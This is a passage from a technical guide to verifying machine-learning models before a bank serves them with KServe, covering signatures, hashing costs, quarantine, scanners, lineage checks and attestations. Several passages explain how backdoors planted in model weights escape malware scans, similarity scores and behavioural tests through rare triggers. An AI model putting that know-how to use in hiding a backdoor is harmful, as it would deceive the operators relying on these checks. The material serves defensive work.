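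Even the image-volume route currently needs custom configuration, according to Kliukovkin, because Kyverno and the policy-controller check the images of containers but don't otherwise find images attached as volumes. The bank can test its own setup by trying to deploy a harmless unsigned model as an image volume.

Packaging a model as an image also affects how fast it starts. Kliukovkin timed three of the routes on one cloud machine with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a 125 MiB/s disk. He left out oci+fetch:// because KServe had not merged it. The test models were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. They consisted of random data plus a tiny real model for the server to load. The table gives the median time in seconds from request to first prediction, over ten runs, or five at 140 GB.

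| Route | 2 GB, first start | 2 GB, later | 14 GB, first start | 14 GB, later | 140 GB, first start | 140 GB, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 38.6 | 11.5 | 443.4 | 11.4 | 4,585.5 | 11.7 |
| Modelcar | 59.6 | 15.4 | 363.3 | 15.2 | 4,603.0 | 15.8 |
| Object storage | 39.6 | 30.0 | 137.8 | 128.4 | 2,318.8 | 2,441.6 |

The first start of the largest model takes about twice as long from an image, because the machine writes the image to disk and then unpacks it elsewhere on the same disk. Later starts take about 12 seconds from an image volume and 41 minutes from object storage. A bank that often adds copies of a large model therefore has a reason to package it as an image even if it doesn't care about signatures.

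The bank shouldn't expect the same times on its own servers. The registry and the object store ran on the test machine, so no data crossed a real network, and the times don't include loading a real language model onto a GPU. The large gap between first and later starts should still appear, because it depends on whether the machine keeps a copy.

Many models will probably still be kept in buckets and on hubs. Kliukovkin calls this the prevailing pattern, though he infers it from KServe's documentation and defaults, not from a count of deployments. For these models, the check has to run during or after the download.

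### A check inside the download step

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's storage initializer verify each model before the server can read it. (The proposal is KServe's RFC #5789, which has nothing to do with the internet standard of the same number.) The initializer is the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte, and KServe already uses it to decrypt encrypted models. Under the proposal, a deployment request could include either or both of these:

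- an expected digest, computed over a manifest of the model's files;
- a signature policy, which gives the location of the OMS bundle and the signer or key that the operator accepts.

The signature policy would also specify the model's name and, where available, its version, to prevent rollback attacks. An expected digest needs no signature, so the bank could use one to serve tiny-random-gpt2.

The proposal assumes that the request is trustworthy. If an engineer downloads a backdoored model and puts its digest in the request, the initializer will confirm that the files match. The bank can prevent this with two checks. First, the admission controller compares the digest in the request with the bank's allow-list, which takes almost no time because the digest is text. The initializer then compares the downloaded files with that digest to confirm that they are the ones the bank approved.

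In "enforce" mode, the pod doesn't serve the model if the check fails or the verifier hits any other error, such as a missing bundle, a trust service that doesn't respond, or a crash. The initializer therefore treats invalid, unattested and undetermined models alike when the request requires a signature. Kliukovkin's reason is the removal attack, in which someone who controls the bucket deletes the signature beside the model.

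This strictness lets the same attacker stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the right tradeoff. An outage at the trust service could also prevent the bank from starting extra copies of an approved model during a busy hour. Verification with a stored key doesn't depend on Sigstore's public servers, and the proposal recommends it for clusters without internet access.

"Warn" mode starts the pod whether or not the check passes, and reports the result in the service's status, an event and a metric. Kliukovkin intends it as a temporary setting for organisations that already run many unverified models, and says it does not guarantee integrity.

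The proposal leaves modelcars and image volumes to admission controllers. It also postpones oci+fetch://, even though no admission check can cover that route, and it doesn't yet deal well with Hugging Face revisions that change.

It is unclear whether KServe has adopted the proposal. It was under review in July 2026, and no later announcement appears to report a merge. Spolti's April 2026 account of version 0.18 lists no model verification. Operators should test for the feature in the version they run, for instance by deploying a model with a deliberately wrong digest.

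### What hashing costs

A common worry is that hashing a large model will delay every start. Kliukovkin tested this by computing SHA-256 digests on the same machine, both while the data arrived and in a second pass after the download.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (change under 0.1%) |
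| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash each piece before the next one arrived. A second pass over the 140 GB model added nearly 20 minutes. The 14 GB model fitted into the machine's memory, so the second pass could avoid much of the slow reading from disk, but the 140 GB model had to be read from disk again. In the 2 GB test, each download took under four seconds, and other variations in timing were much larger than the time added by hashing.

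The result depends on download speed. The test machine received 140 GB at about 63 MB a second. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of about 8.6 GB, can take a processor up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Even that rate, roughly 330 MB a second, is five times as fast as the download. But on a server that reads models from fast local disks at several gigabytes a second, hashing on one processor core could take longer than loading.

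Kliukovkin timed only the hashing. Checking a signature takes extra time, and with Sigstore's identity-based signatures it may involve requests to outside servers. This extra time doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it is probably short compared with a 37-minute download, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

He also has a stake in the outcome because he wrote both the proposal and KServe's two newer image routes. He discloses this and has published the test code and raw data so that others can repeat the measurements.

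With a 140 GB model, the storage initializer ran out of memory and Kubernetes killed it. Kliukovkin fixed this by quadrupling the initializer's memory limit. On a cluster that enforces verification, an engineer could mistake such a crash for a rejected model, so the bank should log the cause of each failed start.

### Models already on a volume

KServe can also attach an existing storage volume directly, in which case there may be no download for the initializer to check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool for this case, the model-validation-operator. (In Kubernetes, an "operator" is a program that automates an administrator's work, so "the validator" is a clearer name for it here.)

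An administrator creates a policy that gives the paths of the model and its signature, and the expected signer. An engineer then labels any pod whose model should be checked. When Kubernetes creates a labeled pod, the validator adds an init container, which verifies the model on the volume with the OMS tool. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

The validator has three limits that matter to a bank. First, it skips pods without the label, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. An engineer could therefore avoid the check by omitting the label, unless an admission rule refuses unlabeled pods that mount model storage. Second, the validator currently supports only one policy per namespace, so the bank would probably need separate namespaces for models from IBM and NVIDIA. Third, as Kliukovkin points out, it can't compare a model with an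 expected digest. It would refuse the toy model unless somebody signed it first, even though the bank has approved its exact bytes.

The validator is awkward to combine with a KServe download because the two steps aren't connected. Kubernetes runs init containers one after another, so the bank would have to run the validator after the initializer, or the validator would look for the model in an empty folder. Sigstore gives no timings for the validator. Since it reads files that are already on disk, it should add a similar amount of time to Kliukovkin's second pass, which added 7% to the download time at 14 GB and 53% at 140 GB.

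Sigstore describes the tool as an early version under rapid development. Sigstore plans to move verification into the policy-controller, so that a cluster could reject a model before admitting the pod. That would suit models packaged as images, where a signed manifest can be checked in place of the files, but not models that the pod downloads later.

### Changes between the check and the load

A check covers the files as they were when it ran. If the server reads them later, somebody may have changed them in between, a weakness known as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The following could happen at the bank even with verification in the download step:

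1. At 9:00 the initializer downloads Granite, verifies it and exits. The model server loads the weights into memory.
2. At 11:00 an attacker who has taken over another container in the same pod alters the weight file in the shared folder. The server goes on using the weights it has already loaded.
3. At 15:00 the server crashes. Kubernetes restarts only that container, so the initializer doesn't run again.
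4. The server loads the altered weights, and nothing has checked them.

Kliukovkin acknowledges both parts of this problem, the writable folder and the skipped check. His design gives the model server read-only access to the folder, which keeps a compromised server from altering its own model but doesn't stop other containers with write access from changing the files. He leaves those containers to cluster policy. The bank could keep unrelated containers out of the pod and limit who may run commands inside it.

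Image volumes reduce the risk of someone changing the model files, because Kubernetes mounts them as read-only and no container in the pod needs to write to them. An attacker who controls the whole machine could still change the files, but could also replace the server software or read customers' questions from memory.

The bank could also replace the entire pod whenever the server crashes, so that the initializer downloads and checks the model again. For a 140 GB model in object storage, this would take that copy out of service for about 40 minutes. Another option is to check the files repeatedly while the service runs. Sigstore's validator has a prototype mode that does this from a container running alongside the server.

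Caches lengthen the gap because a cached copy may be weeks old when a server loads it. Spolti describes how KServe can download a model to a group of machines in advance for later services to use. To avoid hashing the cached copy at every start, the bank might store the result of an earlier check, but it should file that result under the model's digest. If it used the address hf://meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct instead, a different model that later appeared there would be treated as approved. Even with a digest, the stored result shows only that those bytes once passed. The bank still has to make sure that the cached files contain those bytes, either by hashing them again or by keeping them where nobody can write.

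### Hashing on the GPU

The last possible place to check a model is the memory of the GPU that runs it. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash models there. One motive is NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can move weights from storage straight to the GPU. A check on the main processor would need its own copy of the data, which would cancel much of the benefit of the direct transfer.

Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file from start to finish, which makes poor use of a GPU's thousands of small processors. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one digest is left, which forms a Merkle tree. Sentry's fastest version reads the weights in place and needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies all the weights into one continuous block, which doubled the memory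 requirement to about 17 GB.

On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The low figure is for GPT2 with SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up, and the high figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. For a bank that uses SHA-256, the more relevant figures are about 30 times at best on the A6000 and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

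These ratios may overstate the GPU's advantage. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with sequential hashing on a machine with 64 processor cores. OMS can hash large files in portions, so hashing those portions in parallel across the cores would narrow the difference. The largest model tested, at 8.6 GB, is also small by current standards. GPUDirect ran in a compatibility mode that still passes data through main memory.

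Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system for Intel GPUs. They emphasise that an attacker with access to the connection between the main processor and the GPU could alter the weights after the processor has checked them and before the GPU uses them. They say their system cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they support this with general descriptions of how performance scales and give no timings. At the 32 GB a second they cite for the connection, moving 100 GB to the GPU would take about three seconds before any hashing.

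Spoczynski and Melara's sample code also leaves open the gap they describe. It reads the model file and sends the contents to the GPU for hashing, then opens the file again to load the model. An attacker who swapped the file between the two reads would get altered weights past the check. To close the gap, the code would have to load the same bytes it hashed. Hardware proof that the verification ran correctly depends on an Intel feature that they list as future work.

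Sentry hashes the weights the GPU will use, so it would catch the altered file in the 15:00 restart if the server ran the check each time it loaded the model. But its hash tree produces a different digest from ordinary SHA-256, so IBM's existing signature on Granite wouldn't help, and someone would have to sign the model again using Sentry's method. The digest also covers only the weights, so the bank would still have to check the configuration and tokenizer files before the server read them.

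## Quarantine, inspection and local attestation of unattested models

The bank can hash the files that a server loads to confirm that they are the ones it approved, but hashing doesn't help it decide whether to approve a model that nobody has signed. Suppose the bank's complaints team wants complaint-sorter-2b, a model that a small publisher uploaded to Hugging Face. According to its README, the model is Granite 3.2 2B fine-tuned on customer complaints. The gate finds no signature and no policy entry, so it returns "unattested" and "unregistered" and refuses the model.

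### Block, quarantine, or record the risk

The bank could simply block unsigned models. KServe's proposed verification does this in "enforce" mode, where a service that requires a signature doesn't start without one. Blocking requires no judgement, and it gives the complaints team a reason to look for a signed model first. But the bank would lose access to most models on Hugging Face, and teams that need an unsigned model would start asking for exceptions. If managers grant those exceptions without examining the files, the bank will admit models on less evidence than a more flexible rule would require.

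*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that can also quarantine a model, holding it where staff can examine it but production can't use it. The gate checks file formats, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also accept reports from tools that monitored the model while it ran. It writes a machine-readable record whatever it decides.

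In one example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its format can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, what the scan found, and how to fix the problems, such as by repackaging the files in a permitted format or obtaining a signature. If the organisation then loads the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and detects an attempt to open a network connection, the gate can move the model from quarantine to blocked.

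In this four-page paper from March 2026, Tan and colleagues describe the gate's design and a plan for evaluating it, but they report no results. They intend to test the gate against a reconstructed attack on a software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. One planned measure is coverage, the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model could score very well on coverage without recognising any attack, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will be at least as informative.

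Microsoft and NVIDIA are more permissive in their joint guidance on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance for Microsoft in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", using signatures to confirm that a file matches the one originally published. If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk, which leaves it free to deploy the model. The companies also recommend controls around the model that staff can update quickly, such as input filters and access restrictions.

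The value of a risk record depends on what it controls. If an engineer writes "integrity not established" in a spreadsheet and the gate then admits the model, deleting the signature does not hinder an attacker. If the record names the exact digests, the permitted use and the person who accepted the risk, the gate can check it and treat it as an approval.

The bank can block complaint-sorter-2b at its production gate, have staff examine it in quarantine, and record the remaining risks if they release it. How thoroughly they should examine it depends on its use, since a model that sorts internal post can do less harm than one that advises customers.

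### From download to decision

A quarantine procedure for complaint-sorter-2b could have these steps:

1. **Fix the digest.** The bank's import service downloads one exact revision, computes the digest of every file, and stores the files where nothing else can write.
2. **Refuse formats that can run code on loading.**
3. **Scan the files** that remain.
4. **Compare the digests** with the publisher's release, and search again for a signature.
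5. **Test the lineage** of the weights.
6. **Run behavioural tests** in isolation.
7. **Decide** whether to release the model, for which use and for how long.
8. **Record** the findings, the gaps and the decision in a signed statement.

The digest comes first because each later finding applies only to the bytes examined. If the scanning and testing teams each downloaded their own copy, the bank could end up with a clean scan of one model and good test results for another.

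The machines that examine the model should have no customer data, no valuable credentials and no route to the internet. The bank also needs to set a deadline for deciding on each quarantined model, and to refuse the model if nobody has decided by then. Otherwise, models that nobody is examining accumulate in quarantine, and the teams waiting for them have a reason to bypass the gate.

### Formats and scanners

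Many publishers have distributed weights as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call other code, so loading an untrusted pickle file can run an attacker's program. A gate can avoid this by refusing all pickle files, even those in which a scanner finds nothing malicious.

Hugging Face developed an alternative called safetensors. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each block of weights with its type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute. This protection comes from the format's design, so unlike a scanner's, it doesn't depend on detecting malicious code. A model can still be dangerous if the software that reads the header has a bug or if another file in the directory contains code. Some models come with Python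 files that build an unusual architecture, and that code runs whatever format the weights are in.

If complaint-sorter-2b came only as a pickle file, the bank could convert it to safetensors on a disposable, isolated machine, since the conversion may involve loading the pickle. The new file would have a new digest, so the bank should record both digests and the conversion that links them. Conversion drops any code in the pickle file but preserves the weights, so any harmful behavior that someone trained into the model would remain.

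A scanner checks model files for signs of malicious code. In 2024, Dang, a vice-president at the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote a description of the scan that open models went through before they entered Microsoft's Azure catalogue. The scan looked for malware, software vulnerabilities, tampering and backdoors, and the description's examples of backdoors were code that runs arbitrary commands and code that contacts the network. A backdoor in a model's weights contains no code, so a scan result of "no backdoors" may not cover it. The bank should check whether it does before relying on the result.

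Help Net Security reports that researchers at F5 Labs, part of another security company, warn against treating a hub's own scanning as a guarantee of safety. To judge a scanner, an operator needs to know what share of malicious files it misses and what share of harmless files it flags. Tan and colleagues have not yet reported these rates for their gate. Even published rates might not hold for the models a bank imports, so the bank should test its own scanner on harmless models it already runs and a collection of known malicious files.

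If the scanner misses none of *n* malicious files, the highest miss rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a perfect score on 300 files, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, and this bound applies only to attacks like those in the collection.

The rarity of malicious models matters too. Suppose that one model in 10,000 contains malicious code, and that the scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million models:

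- it flags 95 malicious models and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real;
- it passes five malicious models among 989,906, or about one in 198,000.

With these invented rates, a clean scan cuts the risk about twentyfold. Someone should look at any file that sets off an alarm, though the explanation will usually be innocent. The low overall risk shouldn't reassure the bank much, because an attacker targeting the bank may have tried the same scanner first.

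### Comparing the copy with the publisher's release

Although nobody signed complaint-sorter-2b, the bank can check whether its copy is the one the publisher released. It needs to compare the copy's digest with one from a source other than the model's Hugging Face page, such as the publisher's separate website or a reply from an email address the bank already had. The bank can also download the same revision again a week later, over a different network, and compare the two copies.

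If all the digests match, anything odd about the model is unlikely to come from a damaged download or a tampered mirror. The comparison won't help if the publisher knowingly released a harmful model, or if an intruder altered the files before the first download and the publisher unknowingly confirmed the altered digest.

The search sometimes finds a signed copy. If the bank holds an unsigned copy of a model from NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, for example, it can download the signed version from there and delete the unsigned one.

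If a publisher is known to sign its models, the bank should release them from quarantine only once it has found the publisher's signature. Otherwise an attacker could alter Granite's weights, delete IBM's signature, and rely on the bank's staff to approve the altered copy. The scan would find nothing because the files would contain no malicious code, and later tests might all miss a well-hidden change to the weights. A copy of Granite without IBM's signature should stay in quarantine until somebody finds the signature or the deadline passes.

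### What the weights reveal about a model's ancestry

The publisher of complaint-sorter-2b claims that the model descends from Granite 3.2 2B. The bank has a signed copy of Granite, so it can test the claim by comparing the two models' weights. One tool for this is Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes.

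The kit first compares the two models' configurations. If the architecture specifications are identical, it classifies the models as related without loading any weights. This is weak evidence for the bank's purpose, because many independently trained models use the same building blocks, and a configuration file doesn't show where the weights came from. The bank should run the second stage whatever the result of the first.

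That stage extracts five signals from the weights. Two of them concern the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word: how the embeddings lie in relation to one another, and how their sizes vary. Two others describe the small normalisation layers and the way that the size of the weights changes through the network. The last compares the weights directly. If **a** and **b** are lists of weights from the same position in two models, their cosine similarity is

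cos(**a**, **b**) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the result for a parent and its descendant stays close to 1. The result is close to 0 for two models that different teams trained from scratch, because weights in the same position are unrelated. The kit combines the five signals into a score between 0 and 1.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. Of the pairs the kit matched, 98.1% were related (precision), and it found 94.6% of the related pairs (recall). It got four of the 111 pairs wrong, and those percentages imply that it missed three related pairs and falsely matched one unrelated pair. It found every ordinary derivative, such as fine-tuned and quantized models. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers and halving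 their width.

These are good results, but Cisco built both the tool and the test, and the test is small. With one false match in 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-match rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. This matters most for the kit's scan mode, which searches for a model's relatives among roughly 150 known base models. At a rate of 1 in 56, a search against unrelated models would produce between two and three false matches on average. The real number is probably lower, since Cisco deliberately included confusing pairs in the test, such as unrelated models with the same tokenizer. Still, the bank should treat a match from a search as a lead and then compare the two models directly.

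A high similarity score for complaint-sorter-2b would support the README's claim about its base model. It would show little about what the publisher added, because a backdoored version of Granite also descends from Granite. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a controlled experiment by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Changes that small would barely affect an overall similarity score.

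The test reveals more when the publisher hasn't said what the model was derived from. For example, "ledger-summariser-2b", the altered Granite that an attacker uploaded under a new name, would match Granite very closely even though its page never mentions Granite. An undisclosed match doesn't prove an attack, because some honest publishers also leave out the base model, but it gives the bank a good reason to hold the model. Because the match identifies the base model, staff can also subtract the signed Granite weights from the suspect ones to see exactly which numbers changed.

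Another Cisco study, *Models Don't Have Passports*, examines whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company trains it further and releases it under its own name. It covers NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen families because public documentation shows that some Nemotron models started from Qwen weights while others did not. The study combines the kit's comparison of weights with VAIL, a separate method that compares how models behave. Because the two methods rely on different evidence, they are less likely to produce the same error, so using both is sensible for a bank that needs to settle a disputed claim.

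### Behavioural tests and backdoor detectors

Next the bank runs complaint-sorter-2b in isolation and monitors the system as well as the model's answers. Tan and colleagues suggest watching for outgoing network connections, unexpected processes and unexpected file writes. A model server that only reads weights and sorts complaints shouldn't produce any of these, so even one is worth investigating.

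The model's answers need two kinds of test. One checks whether it sorts complaints correctly, and the other checks whether it still has the protections of the model it came from. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in safeguards while its performance on ordinary tasks stays the same, according to Help Net Security. The bank can check for this by giving the same harmful requests to complaint-sorter-2b and the signed Granite and comparing the refusals.

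The bank doesn't have to write all these tests itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a free suite that NVIDIA released in December 2026, which includes evaluations based on risk categories that NVIDIA and Microsoft drew up. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has a separate safety index that uses the same categories. It tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be safe but have no use.

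Behavioral tests alone cannot establish what a model is, because models trained on different data can give the same outputs on every test. In *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026), independent researcher Salas trained adapters for the language model Qwen3-14B on decisions made under an old policy and under its replacement. The two policies required conflicting answers in 32 cases. When the prompts left out which policy applied, an adapter trained on the old answers and one trained on the new answers produced identical plans for all 80 test inputs. Salas presents this as proof that it can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

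Tests are even weaker against a deliberate backdoor. If the bank tries 3,000 typical complaints and none produces a harmful answer, the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than about one in 1,000 such complaints would. But an attacker would choose a trigger that typical complaints don't contain, so the estimate doesn't apply to the backdoor.

Backdoor detectors search for suspicious patterns in a model's weights or internal activity, or for inputs that cause a sudden change in its answers. Researchers have to plant backdoors to measure a detector's error rate, so the rate applies only to the kinds they thought to plant. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, and plan to test quarantine decisions on models with planted backdoors. ProjectDiscovery's researchers, who hid a backdoor in a Qwen model, doubt that the tools most companies run would detect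 one. For now, detectors can give good reason to keep a model in quarantine but little reason to release one.

### Signing what the bank examined

Suppose the bank decides to release complaint-sorter-2b for sorting internal copies of complaints. It could add the digests to its allow-list and stop there, as it did for tiny-random-gpt2. But a bare list of digests doesn't record who examined the model, what they found, or what they couldn't establish. A local attestation does. It is a statement about the model, tied to its digests, that the bank itself signs. For this model, the findings might look like this:

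| Subject | What the bank records | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | None found in the repository or on the publisher's website | Who produced the files |
| Formats | Safetensors weights, no loading code | Bugs in the software that reads them |
| Malware scan | Nothing found, with the scanner's name and version | Attacks that the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Digest comparison | Two downloads agree with a digest that the publisher confirmed by email | Changes made before the publisher confirmed it |
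| Lineage | Score of 0.95 against the signed Granite 3.2 2B | The training data and the effects of fine-tuning |
| Behaviour | No harmful answers to 3,000 complaints, no network activity | Inputs unlike those in the test |

The right-hand column is the "open risk" that Microsoft and NVIDIA want organisations to record. The bank signs it together with the digests, so nobody can later attach the findings to a different file or delete the gaps unnoticed.

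The default-deny rule needs no exception for this model. The bank adds an entry that permits complaint-sorter-2b for this use if the import service has signed an attestation with the required findings. The gate then checks the model like any other and blocks it if someone alters the weights or deletes the attestation.

An organisation that signs other people's models must be careful about what its signature means. NVIDIA says it audits the code and weights of open models before shipping them in NIM, its range of packaged model servers, and it signs each one. For a model that another company trained, that signature shows only that NVIDIA shipped those bytes. The bank's attestation likewise shows only that the bank examined the model, so the gate should never accept it where an entry requires the publisher's signature. Otherwise, a careless reviewer could approve an unsigned copy of Granite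 that the IBM entry was meant to block.

The import service's signing key also becomes a valuable target, since anyone who obtains it can approve any model that relies on a local attestation. The machine that runs untrusted models must have no access to the key. Staff or software on that machine can send results to a separate signing service, which checks that the report is complete before signing it.

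### A standard record of who let a component in

SLSA has drafted a format called Dependency Ingestion Provenance, which could hold much of this. It records how one outside component entered an organisation: where it came from, which organisation and system admitted it, when, and the results of any checks. The examples are JavaScript packages, but most of the fields suit a model. The format has three levels:

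| Level | The record | The publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May be unsigned | Optional to report |
| 2 | Signed by the system that admitted the component, which must also have verified its digest or signature | Must be "verified", or "unavailable" if the publisher never provided one |
| 3 | Also entered in a public log, with an account of how the system protected its signing key and kept imports apart | As at level 2 |

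The format records missing evidence separately from failed checks. An admitted component can't have a failed integrity or signature check on its record, but it can reach the highest level without the publisher's signature, as long as the record marks the signature "unavailable". A different value marks a check the system never attempted. For complaint-sorter-2b, the bank would mark both the publisher's signature and the upstream provenance (the publisher's own account of how it made the model) "unavailable".

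The removal attack also applies here. SLSA requires the admitting system to verify the signature when a publisher has signed a component, so the system needs a way to determine whether a signature should exist. If it only checks a directory from which an attacker has deleted the signature file, it will record "unavailable". The requirement to verify integrity helps if the expected digest comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the bank's own allow-list. The bank's list of publishers known to sign also helps, because it shows when a signature should be present.

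A high SLSA level also doesn't mean that anyone has examined the component. Scans are optional at every level, and SLSA doesn't prescribe admission rules; the system only has to record the ones it applied. A model that nobody scanned or tested could therefore have a good record, so the bank's gate should check for the specific findings it needs instead of accepting a level.

A record covers a single artifact, but complaint-sorter-2b has several files, so the bank could package the model as one container image or use the digest of a manifest that lists all the files. It should also keep the permitted use in its own policy instead of the record, because an older gate would ignore an added field that said "internal use only".

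The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) covers the working practices that make SLSA records accurate, which SLSA's format does not address. Microsoft developed it for teams that use open-source software and contributed it to OpenSSF in 2022. Its requirements fall into eight practices: ingest, scan, inventory, update, audit, enforce, rebuild, and fix. An organisation that follows it brings components in through a controlled internal store, scans them, records where it uses each one, and prevents developers from bypassing the store.

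Most of this applies to models with little change. An internal copy of complaint-sorter-2b protects the bank if the publisher deletes or replaces the original, and an inventory shows which services to stop if someone finds a fault. Rebuilding is harder. At its highest maturity level, S2C2F calls for an organisation to rebuild components from source in a trusted environment and sign the results. The bank can't do this for complaint-sorter-2b without the publisher's training data, and even with the data, a second training run might well produce different weights. But the bank can redo simpler steps such as quantization.

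### Models that the bank changes itself

When the bank quantizes Granite, IBM's signature doesn't cover the resulting file, so the file is unattested. Unlike with a stranger's file, the bank knows exactly what it did to the model and can sign a full account of it. CoSAI says signed claims should record a model's transformations.

Suppose the bank wants complaint-sorter-2b to run on cheaper hardware. It could produce a signed internal release as follows:

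1. A build machine fetches the approved files from the internal store and checks them against the local attestation.
2. It quantizes the weights and records the software version, the compiler settings and the format of each block of weights. These are the details that Liu and Tsai found they needed in order to reproduce published files.
3. A second machine repeats the quantization from the same inputs. If the digests agree, an intruder on one of the machines can't have altered the result unnoticed.
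4. Testers run the behavioural tests again on the quantized model, because quantization may have weakened its safeguards.
5. The signing service signs a manifest of the new files, together with a statement that links them to the digests of the original and lists the settings from step 2.
6. An administrator adds an entry for "complaint-sorter-2b-q4, version 1", limited to sorting internal complaints.
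7. When an engineer deploys the model, the gate verifies the bank's signature, finds the entry and returns "valid".

The statement in step 5 should also list what the original attestation left out. Otherwise, a complete record of the quantization could hide the fact that the bank still knows nothing about the publisher's training data.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, and the merged model inherits the unresolved risks of each. If the bank merged signed Granite weights with complaint-sorter-2b, IBM's signature on the Granite weights would not resolve the risks from complaint-sorter-2b.

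The attestation a fine-tuned model needs depends on how the bank stores the result. If the bank keeps the changes in a separate adapter file, IBM's signature still covers the Granite files, and only the adapter needs a new attestation. But the adapter changes how the whole model behaves, so the bank must test and approve the two together. If engineers merge the adapter into the main weights, IBM's signature no longer verifies, and the bank has to sign the whole model.

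A fine-tuned model can also go out of date without any change to its bytes. Suppose the bank trained an adapter on decisions that followed last year's complaints policy, which has since changed. Salas built an admission check for this situation that examines an adapter's training records instead of its answers, and tried it on four adapters. The check refused the two whose training data still contained the 32 outdated answers and admitted the two that Salas had rebuilt without them. It also refused all four deliberately damaged packages, such as one with a substituted adapter. The check applied decisions about the training examples that Salas had prepared earlier, so the trial shows that a gate can act on such decisions but does not show that it can judge a new policy by itself.

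Dependency records can have gaps, however, and Salas points out that these can't be found from the records alone. In a simulation of six policy changes, complete records were enough to find all 40 cases where a training example no longer complied. After Salas removed one important link for each change, only 34 could be found from the records, yet the packages still passed every integrity check. Checking all the remaining examples against the new policy caught the other six.

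The bank has the same problem when it withdraws a model. If it finds a fault in Granite 3.2 2B and adds that model's digests to its deny-list, complaint-sorter-2b and the quantized version will still pass because their digests are different. The statements that link each model to its parents show which descendants to suspend, if somebody recorded every link. To look for unrecorded descendants, the bank can compare the faulty weights with every model in its store. Cisco's kit found all the ordinary derivatives in its benchmark, so it should be good at finding unrecorded fine-tunes, but it may miss a drastically shrunk model.

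## Setting strictness: authority, phased enforcement, exceptions and outages

The bank can't give every model the review that complaint-sorter-2b received. Its engineers may want to try dozens of models a month, most of them for an afternoon on a machine with no customer data. If every trial had to wait for a full review, engineers would soon find ways around the gate. But relaxing the rule everywhere could let unexamined models reach customers.

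### Scaling the requirements to the model's authority

In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, the independent researcher Brandes (2026) proposes a rule that becomes stricter as an artifact gains the power to do harm. Brandes scores an artifact from 0 to 3 on four conditions. One is execution authority, meaning what the artifact could affect where it runs. The other three describe how well the organisation controls the artifact.

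| Score | Execution authority | Object identity | Ingress path | Revocation capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing executes or loads it | A moving target, such as "latest" | Direct download from the public internet | No record of where it is and no way to block it |
| 1 | Test use, without sensitive credentials or effects on production | A name whose contents can change | A developer's download, with informal checks | Removal by hand from known places |
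| 2 | Builds, staging or controlled servers, with some access to internal systems | A fixed version or digest | An internal store, mirror or approved catalogue | A central way to block or replace it |
| 3 | Production, credentials or regulated work | A fixed version backed by signatures, checksums or enforced policy | Only a governed route, with approval, scanning and logs | Fast central removal that leaves an audit record |

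Let A be the authority score, and I, G and R the scores for identity, ingress and revocation. The organisation may admit the artifact directly if

min(I, G, R) ≥ A.

Only the lowest of the three control scores counts, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For instance, a digest identifies the model the bank admitted, but doesn't help the bank find the servers running that model after someone discovers a backdoor. Brandes calls the shortfall, A − min(I, G, R), the custody deficit, and sets it to zero when the result is negative.

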